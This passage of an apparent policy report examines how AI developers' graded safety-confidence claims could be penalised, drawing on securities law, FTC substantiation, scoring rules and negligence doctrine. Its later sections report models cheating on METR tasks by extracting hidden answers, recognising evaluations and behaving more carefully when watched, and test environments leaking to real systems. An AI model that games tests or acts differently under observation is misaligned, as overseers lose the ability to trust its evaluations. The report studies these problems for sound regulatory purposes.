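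Advertising law comes closest to a system of graded claims. Under a policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984), an advertiser who writes "tests prove" must, before publishing the claim, have at least the level of support the advertisement describes. If the advertisement does not mention a level of support, the advertiser needs a "reasonable basis", which depends on the product, the type of claim, the consequences if it is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence for claims about safety features.

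A confidence grade explicitly states the level of support for a claim, so the FTC's approach would be easy to apply to grades. If the hypothetical developer ran 500 tests and claimed Grade 2, it would break the rule even if its safeguards were excellent. Passing another 3,000 tests after release would not undo the violation, although the FTC might then decide not to bring a case. Approval from an industry body would not automatically protect the developer.

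The table shows how each rule would treat the three kinds of wrong claim.

| Rule | Known to be false | Careless | Reasonable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11, the company | Liable | Liable | Liable for facts; usually not for a sincere opinion |
| Section 11, directors and banks | Liable | Liable | Not liable if they prove a reasonable investigation |
| Rule 10b-5 | Liable | Usually not liable, though lower courts generally accept recklessness | Not liable |
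| Safe harbour for forecasts | Liable, unless adequate warnings protect the company | Not liable | Not liable |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Fine or prison | No criminal penalty | No criminal penalty |
| FTC's rule on support | Violation | Violation if the support was inadequate | No violation of this rule, but the FTC can challenge a false claim separately |

### How large a penalty would have to be

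The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer that cares only about money will take the higher grade when

$$G > q \times d \times F$$

where $G$ is the extra profit from the higher grade, $q$ is the chance that the claim is false, $d$ is the chance that someone detects a false claim, and $F$ is the extra penalty for a false claim at the higher grade.

Suppose the higher grade is worth $50 million in extra profit and investigators detect half of all false claims. The penalty must be more than $100 million to deter a claim that is certain to be false, and at least $10 billion to deter every claim that is more than 1% likely to be false. SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation would deter none of these claims, because even one certain to be false would cost the developer only $500,000 on average.

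A regulator could use the same formula to set penalties by grade. If a developer claims confidence $c$, the regulator might accept a chance of error of up to $1-c$. The penalty that makes any greater risk unprofitable is

$$F = \frac{G}{d(1-c)}$$

| Confidence claimed | Accepted chance of error | Extra penalty if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $1 billion |
| 95% | 5% | $2 billion |
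| 99% | 1% | $10 billion |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | $100 billion |

Penalties of this size would rarely work in practice. If a developer could pay at most $2 billion before going bankrupt, a $10 billion fine would deter it no more than a $2 billion one, so it would still make claims with up to a 5% chance of being false. The fines would also be harsh on honest developers. A developer that accurately claimed 99% confidence would lose an average of $50 million in penalties, which is all it stood to gain from the grade.

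Penalizing the developer for overstating its evidence, as the FTC does, would require much smaller fines. A developer that claims Grade 2 with 500 tests is certain to be wrong about its evidence, even though it may have only a small chance of being wrong about its safeguards. This makes $q$ equal to 1, so a penalty above $100 million is enough. If auditors inspected every test log and caught 95% of overstated grades, about $53 million would be enough. Investigators could also act before anyone was hurt, and a developer with adequate evidence would not risk this fine.

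By this measure, the largest fines in force might be enough to deter companies from overstating their evidence. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion €300 million. Treating euros and dollars as equal, that would comfortably deter the company from overstating a grade with $50 million at stake. If the same fine applied to false safety claims in general, it would deter only claims with more than a one in three chance of being false.

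### Rewarding accurate confidence

Fines for overstated evidence do little to make a developer report its confidence accurately when the evidence is open to judgment. A proper scoring rule is designed for that purpose. It charges forecasters according to the probability they stated and what then happened, in such a way that they expect to pay least by stating what they really believe. Under the quadratic rule, a developer that reports probability $r$ for a claim loses $(1-r)^2$ if the claim is true and $r^2$ if it is false. If the developer's actual belief is $p$, its expected loss is

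$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the report matches the belief. A developer that is 90% sure of a claim and says so has an expected loss of 0.0900. If it reports 99%, its expected loss rises to 0.0981. The rule also discourages excessive caution, because a developer that is 99% sure but reports 90% raises its expected loss from 0.0099 to 0.0180.

The quadratic rule only weakly penalizes overstatement near certainty, where many safety claims lie. A developer that is 99% sure and reports 99.9% increases its expected loss by less than 1%. Under a logarithmic rule, where the loss is $-\ln r$ if the claim is true and $-\ln(1-r)$ if it is false, the increase would be about 25%. Anyone who reported 100% and was wrong would face an infinite loss.

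No scoring rule works well for rare catastrophes. Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance that its model causes a disaster at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in a million. After a year without a disaster, their quadratic losses differ by about one hundred-millionth, although one estimate is a hundred times the other. It would take thousands of years of operation to tell which was closer to the truth. If a disaster did occur, the developer might not survive to pay the penalty.

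A developer can instead be scored on smaller claims that someone can check within weeks or months, such as:

- the scoring software recognises at least 95% of harmful answers;
- an outside team that repeats the 3,000 tests will find no more than two failures;
- skilled attackers will not find a general jailbreak in four weeks;
- staff will take the model offline within seven days in an unannounced drill.

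The developer would write a probability beside each claim before the check. Using many small claims also makes the charges affordable. If a developer could gain $50 million by reporting 99% instead of 90% on a single claim, the regulator would have to charge about $6.2 billion per unit of quadratic loss to cancel the gain. If the developer had to exaggerate 100 claims by the same amount to gain the same $50 million, about $62 million per unit would be enough.

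The assessor would have to choose the claims, because a developer could otherwise pick easy ones. A good record on small claims shows that the developer judges its own tests well, but it is weaker evidence that the developer can judge the risk of a catastrophe, which may depend on things no test covers.

### How developers might respond to penalties

Penalties might lead developers to avoid tests that could produce bad news. Lengerich (2024) made this objection to SB 1047's perjury clause. He argued that fear of prosecution would probably discourage companies from collecting evidence about the dangers the bill addressed, and compared this to the way fear of liability makes companies hostile to whistleblowers. The objection is strong against penalties that depend on what the developer knew, because ignorance is then a defence. It is much weaker if a developer must have a set amount of evidence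 before it can claim a grade, because a developer that skips the tests can't claim the grade.

That reply does not help with dangers the developer makes no claim about. Lengerich proposes that the government collect money from the whole industry to pay for evaluations, so that careful companies do not bear the cost alone. He also wants specific duties that an official can test, such as screening DNA sequences for known pathogens before synthesis. A developer may also stop looking for failures after release. To discourage this, a regulator could reduce the penalty for developers that report a problem promptly and increase it for those that wait for someone else to find it.

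If high grades bring large penalties, every developer might claim the lowest grade, and buyers would learn nothing from it. Regulators can prevent this by giving developers a reason to claim higher grades, for instance by requiring Grade 3 for the general release of a model in the Critical tier. Some developers that claim a low grade will still be honestly reporting weak evidence, which is useful for buyers to know. The scheme fails only if developers with strong evidence also claim the lowest grade, which is most likely when the law punishes reasonable mistakes as severely as lies.

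Companies can also stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors sued a company that had not discussed an international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, although one of its subsidiaries stored high-sulfur fuel oil. The company's share price fell 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even where another regulation required disclosure. An omission violates the rule only if it makes the company's statements misleading.

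The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which does punish a company for omitting a required fact from its registration statement. An AI law could work the same way by listing what a model report must contain and treating a blank entry as a violation. Executives might still become more guarded in interviews and blog posts, where open discussion of catastrophic risk may be valuable. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by punishing informal remarks only if the speaker knew they were false, while keeping the stricter standard for the report.

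Penalties may lead developers to have lawyers write their safety claims, and a system card full of warnings that "results may vary" and "new attacks may emerge" would protect the developer without informing anyone. The securities safe harbour is meant to prevent this by requiring cautions to be meaningful and to identify important factors. For a safety claim, a meaningful caution might say that the developer tested only English requests and that one tester had found a promising attack but had no time to finish it. Required fields for the number of tests, the failures and the conditions would leave less room for evasive prose. Some defensive writing is probably unavoidable, but it does little harm if the numbers are complete.

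### Consequences other than fines

A regulator could use the grade to decide how widely a developer may release its model. In the invented scheme, Grade 1 might allow access for a few hundred vetted testers, Grade 2 for business customers under monitoring, and Grade 3 for the public. A developer that lost Grade 3 would have to return to the narrower release until it had new evidence. Withdrawing a grade would be quicker than a lawsuit and would work even if nobody was at fault. But the developer would keep what it had already earned, which would be $12.5 million if the $50 million arrived evenly over a year and the regulator withdrew the grade after three months. Withdrawal is therefore enough for a reasonable mistake, but a developer that knew its claim was false should also be fined.

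Safe harbours reward developers with protection from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many civil suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI products. In return, they would have to publish a model card and the specification that guides the model's behaviour, and keep both up to date. The shield would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. A developer whose published evidence was weak could still qualify, as long as it disclosed what the law required. A graded version could protect only developers whose records fully supported the grade they claimed, and only against harms that the claim covered.

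NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) reports that few of the people who advised the US government on AI accountability discussed safe harbours, and that some doubted developers should have one for harms their systems cause. Several preferred to protect researchers, and perhaps auditors, who evaluate AI systems in good faith. One organisation warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission an audit mainly to escape liability. The danger is greatest if any audit gives protection from liability, since a company would then buy the cheapest one.

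A cap on liability is a more limited form of protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the US nuclear industry must pay after a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap, with certification by a federal body, could persuade AI developers to adopt strict documentation voluntarily. They acknowledge that an accident could cause more damage than the cap would let victims recover. They also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Similarly, an AI developer would be liable if its weak safeguards let an attacker build a weapon.

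Capping liability also weakens deterrence. If the extra penalty for a false claim in the earlier calculation were capped at $1 billion, it would deter only claims more than 10% likely to be false. A legislature could reduce this problem by capping only compensation for reasonable mistakes. Careless and dishonest developers would then remain liable for the full damage, which would give every developer a reason to keep records proving it took care.

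Insurers have a reason to check a grade before relying on it, because their own money is at stake. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how well operators govern risk, as well as whether they obey the rules. Good documentation can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. An AI insurer could charge less for a well-supported Grade 3 claim, and the developer would benefit at once instead of after a court case. But if the insurance also paid the fines for overstated grades, those fines would lose much of their effect, unless the insurer raised the premium for poor evidence or refused to cover deliberate falsehoods.

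With a warranty, the developer promises to pay its customers if the claim is wrong, whoever is at fault. Suppose the developer offers to pay $100 million in total if its safeguards fail on 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests or more. If it believes the claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, it expects to pay about $1 million on average. A competitor with a 20% chance of being wrong would expect to pay $20 million, so it has less reason to make the same promise. A developer's willingness to offer a warranty therefore gives buyers some evidence that its claim is right, even if they never see the tests.

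The contract would need an agreed way to measure failure. An independent laboratory could send the model 3,000 new prohibited requests, and the developer would pay if eight or more got past the safeguards. Safeguards with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would trigger the payment by chance only about 1.2% of the time, while those with a rate of 1 in 100 would almost always trigger it. But a warranty compensates only the customers who signed the contract. The victims of a cyberattack planned with the model would get nothing from it, so warranties cannot replace public penalties for the most dangerous failures.

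### When a new attack appears after release

Suppose the invented developer met every requirement for Grade 3. Three months after release, someone publishes a way to disguise prohibited requests. The method spreads until the safeguards fail on 1 in 50 prohibited requests, which is twenty times the claimed limit.

If the attack method was new to everyone and the developer's tests were sound, the developer's claim was reasonable but wrong. The developer would not have broken the FTC's rule on support, because it had the evidence it claimed to have at the time. The regulator could withdraw Grade 3 and limit access to the model until the developer fixed and retested the safeguards. Customers could collect on a warranty if the contract covered new attacks. A fine would serve little purpose and might discourage developers from claiming high grades even when they have good evidence.

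But the developer would have been careless if researchers had published the method a month before release and nobody at the company had tried it. How careless would depend on the grade it claimed. At Grade 2, it vouched only for the stated test conditions, so an attack outside them might not make the claim false. At Grade 3, it also vouched that those conditions matched real use, so by ignoring a published attack it would have overstated its evidence. That would justify a fine large enough to remove the extra profit it made from claiming the higher grade.

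If the developer's own testers had found the method and a manager had left it out of the list of known doubts, the claim would be dishonest. The developer should then face the largest fine and lose any safe harbour or cap on its liability. A law modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley could also punish the executive who signed, if prosecutors could prove the executive knew.

An honest developer can also become dishonest after release. Once its staff confirm that the new method works, it knows the Grade 3 claim no longer holds. If it kept advertising the grade for another month to complete a large sale, it would be making a claim it knew to be false, however good its original tests were.

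## What changes when evaluations have no track record

A penalty for careless claims works only if a regulator or court can tell how much evidence would have been enough. In older industries, they can compare a company's evidence with past cases. In AI, nobody keeps a record of how often models that passed their safety evaluations went on to cause harm. Developers have not agreed on how to run the evaluations, and no court appears to have ruled on how much testing a frontier developer owes the public.

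### What each gap weakens

The lack of a record of outcomes weakens the confidence figure. A weather forecaster can base her 95% on a record of past forecasts, but a developer can only calculate its figure from its test sample.

The formula that gave the number of test requests also gives the number of claims a regulator would have to follow. If 59 Grade 2 claims in a row proved true, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such claims hold. For Grade 3, where developers claim 99%, supporting that rate with the same confidence would take 299 true claims in a row. If five developers each released six models a year with one claim per model, they would need about two years to reach 59 claims and ten years to reach 299. By then, the early results might be weak evidence about new models.

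The lack of agreed standards makes grades hard to compare. Two developers could each earn Grade 2 by running 3,000 tests without a failure, even if only one of them counted partial instructions for a weapon as a failure. Auditors have the same difficulty because they have no accepted procedure for judging the tests.

The lack of rulings mainly affects penalties for carelessness. A court needs no precedent to see that a developer that deletes failed tests is lying. But a developer that used a popular benchmark without checking its questions can't predict whether a court would call that reasonable.

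### One model, three measurements

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a scoring rule. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

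| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. The interval under the standard rule excludes both other estimates because it accounts for chance in the results but not for uncertainty about the rule. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, so the upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work.

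METR still reached a conclusion about risk. Relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, it judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and did not reach OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement. A grading scheme would need to grade the measurement and the conclusion separately, because the measurement deserves a low grade and the conclusion may deserve a higher one. However, part of the evidence for the conclusion came from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging. OpenAI could also have legally blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of them.

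### Faults in standard benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set. When OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the full set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also reports that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts, which the models must have seen in training.

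OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that one too and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. An automated pipeline counted 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Some of the faults make a model look weaker than it is, for example when a test requires a function name that isn't in the problem description. Others make it look stronger, because the test accepts incomplete work. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Tests that reject correct work are the greater worry for an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since they hide what the model can do.

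A law that named either benchmark would have required developers to use a faulty test. A safer law would require them to audit a sample of their test items, including the ones their models failed, and report what they found.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in testing than in real use if it can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of evaluations from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

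In a more recent study of six models, published in November 2026, OpenAI compared a test of whether models heed warnings with similar situations in real use of Codex, its programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

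Counting a model's unprompted remarks about being tested can miss many of the tests it can identify. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Anthropic models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A developer that searched only for unprompted remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

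Anthropic also checks a model's internal states for signs that it recognizes a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of automated audit transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card contains little information about whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

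It is hard to guess whether a new evaluation will make a model look better or worse than it does in real use. In OpenAI's study, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. One explanation is that they misjudged what the test was for. Models that correctly inferred that they should heed a warning succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they should resist a malicious instruction. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match tests to real cases.

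Another experiment found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

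Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a measure of the gap:

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is how often a behavior occurs under test-like conditions and $P_D$ how often it occurs under conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer claims that it schemes in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false. Running more tests of the same kind would never reveal this.

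The effect of a missing track record depends on the kind of claim. A claim that a model can do something still holds, because one demonstration is enough. A claim about how often it does something becomes weaker. A claim that it rarely does something it could suppress, such as deceiving people, may be the opposite of the truth. If nobody can estimate the gap, Vishwarupe and colleagues call the claim undetermined.

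If the invented developer's model recognised 60% of the 3,000 prohibited requests as tests and handled them more carefully, only the other 1,200 would be evidence about real use. Even if those were otherwise typical, they would support a bound of only about 1 in 400. An evaluator can also decline to reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

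### Claims about the test conditions

In 2026 several developers disclosed that tests they believed to be isolated had reached real systems. Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" because of added uncertainty, which it attributed to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

When a model under test reaches a real outside system, the leak harms that system's owner and weakens the evidence from the test. The model may have found answers or tools outside the test, and staff who missed the connection may have missed other behavior too. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may also act more recklessly than it would against a target it knew was real.

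"We ran the tests in isolation" is therefore a safety claim that needs its own evidence. A developer could provide it by keeping complete network records, having someone who did not build the test environment try to break out of it, and planting a decoy system that raises an alarm on contact. A sensible rule would cap each safety claim's grade at the grade of the claim about its test conditions. In the invented scheme, a developer with 4,603 clean tests would then get only Grade 1 if its sole evidence of isolation was the word of the engineer who set up the environment.

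### How courts treat a new precaution

Courts have dealt with unsettled technology before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges and coal lost in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt new and available devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what precautions are required.

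An AI developer might still be liable even if it showed that its competitors tested just as little. SB 1047 was amended to require reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance. If it had become law in that form, a court could still have asked why every developer stopped at 500 tests instead of running 3,000.

Hand later expressed the comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if

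$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. For AI, $P$ is the number that a track record would supply. But a court can often do without an exact figure if the precaution is cheap. Suppose that 2,500 more tests would cost $25,000 and the possible loss is $1 billion. The tests are worth running if they reduce the probability of that loss by more than 1 in 40,000. An expensive precaution, such as delaying a release for six months, would be much harder to judge without a record.

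Voluntary standards can also help a court decide what is reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework already carries weight in US negligence law. One suggested action in its companion guide for generative AI is to plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that developers without such a plan appear to be breaching a duty of care, even if many competitors also lack one.

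A plaintiff could probably use the NIST framework as evidence, but a breach is much less certain because NIST tells organisations to apply the framework as best suits their needs and resources. A victim would still have to show that the missing plan contributed to the harm. The framework's larger weakness for graded claims is that it describes how to manage risk but does not specify how many tests are needed to support a given level of confidence.

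### Whether a judge would admit the evidence

Few jurors could assess an AI evaluation without an expert. In US federal courts, the judge first decides whether the expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors a judge may consider. The table applies them to the invented safeguard test and to a broader opinion about the same model.

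| Factor in *Daubert* | Failures counted in 3,000 defined requests | An opinion that the whole system is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes, by repeating the run | Only in part, because it includes judgments about future attackers |
| Has it had peer review? | The statistics have; the set of requests may not have | Some of the methods have, but few finished safety cases |
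| What is its error rate? | Calculable for sampling; unknown for scoring mistakes and test recognition unless someone measured them | Unknown |
| Do standards control its use? | The developer's own plan and some draft guidance | No agreed ones |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | The arithmetic, yes; its relevance to real attacks is open to dispute | They disagree |

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must also check the reliability of experts who rely on experience, but may choose the factors that suit the case. No single factor is decisive, so a skilled red-teamer might be able to testify about a weak test even if they can't give an error rate.

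These rules could favour developers. A victim usually has to prove that the testing was inadequate, so if the judge excludes the victim's expert, the case may fail. A developer also needs a reliable method if it wants to use its own evaluations in its defence, but it may win without presenting any evaluations. This gives developers a reason to prefer that evaluation methods stay unsettled.

*Daubert* also does not bind the states that have passed frontier AI laws. Courts in New York and Illinois ask mainly whether specialists generally accept a new scientific method. California courts apply much the same test to new scientific techniques, though judges there also review an expert's reasoning. In all three states, the lack of agreed standards may weaken a case more than the lack of a known error rate.

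### Whether grading is premature

One position is that grades and penalties should wait. An official "95% confidence" label would make METR's measurement look far more certain than METR thought it was. Penalties would be arbitrary if developers could be fined for relying on a benchmark that the field had recommended a few months earlier. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* quotes OpenAI as wanting to know how its models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test", and a grade based on tests would not cover most of those situations.

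Early rules could also entrench large companies. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) records the concern that mandatory certification before release would favor established companies, because they can most easily afford it. It still argues that developers should be responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed, throughout the systems' lives.

The opposing view is that waiting will not produce the missing record. Developers already release models based on safety claims, and if those claims are vague, nobody can later count how many were right. AISI took a similar view in 2024. It did not expect high confidence from its first sketches of safety cases, and thought it was not yet possible to write full ones for much more advanced models. But it wanted to start well before then, because detailed arguments are easier to check for flaws. According to Ziosi and others,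 California's reasoning for SB 53 is also that disclosure can supply the evidence future rules will need.

The two positions depend partly on whether lessons carry over between generations of models. If each new model invalidated the tests for the last one, a record would go out of date as fast as it grew. Test recognition seems to have this problem, since a new generation may detect that an environment is artificial when the previous one did not. Other lessons should last longer, such as how often scoring software misses a harmful answer or developers overlook a leak.

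There is a strong case for waiting before asking developers for a percentage confidence in a whole system's safety or fining them heavily for being wrong. The case is weak for narrow claims that someone can check within months, since postponing those would save developers little and leave regulators with the same lack of evidence later.

### Ways to start without precedent

A regulator could set a ceiling on the grade of any claim. In the invented scheme, nobody could claim Grade 3 until 59 Grade 2 claims had held up under outside checks. The regulator would need to publish a condition for raising the ceiling, or the ceiling might become permanent. A ceiling would stop developers from claiming more than the field can support, but it would also remove the reward for better evidence. If the law required Grade 3 before the general release of a model in the Critical tier, the ceiling would ban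 all such releases. Legislators might want such a ban, but they should decide on it openly.

Another approach is to assign the lower grade whenever the evidence supports two. A claim that a model's time horizon is below 50 hours would fail under this rule if it were true only when cheating was scored as failure. Vishwarupe and colleagues' undetermined class has a similar effect. The rule works only if developers report their results under every reasonable scoring method, since a developer could escape it by reporting only the most flattering result. It could also reduce nearly every claim to Grade 1, because a critic can usually think of another way to score a test.

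Comparing a new model with one already in use avoids some of these measurement problems, because a biased test may be biased in the same way for both. METR made this kind of comparison for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it called a "low-risk incremental improvement" partly because it saw no risky changes in the model's design or training incentives. The method requires that someone has closely monitored the older model in real use, since a lack of reported harm may otherwise only mean that nobody looked for it.

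Comparing each model with the previous one can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten releases is 10% riskier than the one before, every comparison looks acceptable, but the last model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and at least four times that for GPT-5.6 Sol, even when it counted cheating as failure. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, and each judgment may have been sound when METR made it. A regulator could limit this increase by requiring comparison with a fixed older model as well as the latest one.

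Developers could also register predictions before release and have an outsider score them later. For example, a developer might give a 90% probability that an independent laboratory, sampling real prohibited requests during the first three months, will estimate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. With enough predictions, a scoring rule would show which developers judge their own evidence well. This would require a public register, precisely worded predictions and an outsider with access to data on real use.

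Current practice falls short of this. Graders estimated that reproducing teams' work on a biology exercise without Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would. Anthropic could have avoided this complaint by registering a number in advance. Developers could still distort the record by withdrawing models before the deadline, so the outsider should count unresolved predictions separately.

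Penalties could start low and rise as standards settle. The EU did something similar when it imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models a year before its power to fine them began. From the first day, a regulator could punish false statements about the evidence. Fines for careless testing could follow once a standards body had published a method and outside teams had used it successfully on several models, and fines for giving a claim the wrong confidence grade would come last.

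The steps must take effect either on fixed dates or when certain events occur. Fixed dates may arrive before the standards are ready. If events trigger the steps, developers would gain from delaying the standards, and they might rush to release their riskiest models while the fines were still small. A regulator could respond by keeping fixed dates for fines for careless testing and judging early cases against the best methods available at the time, as the court did in the case about tugboats' radios.
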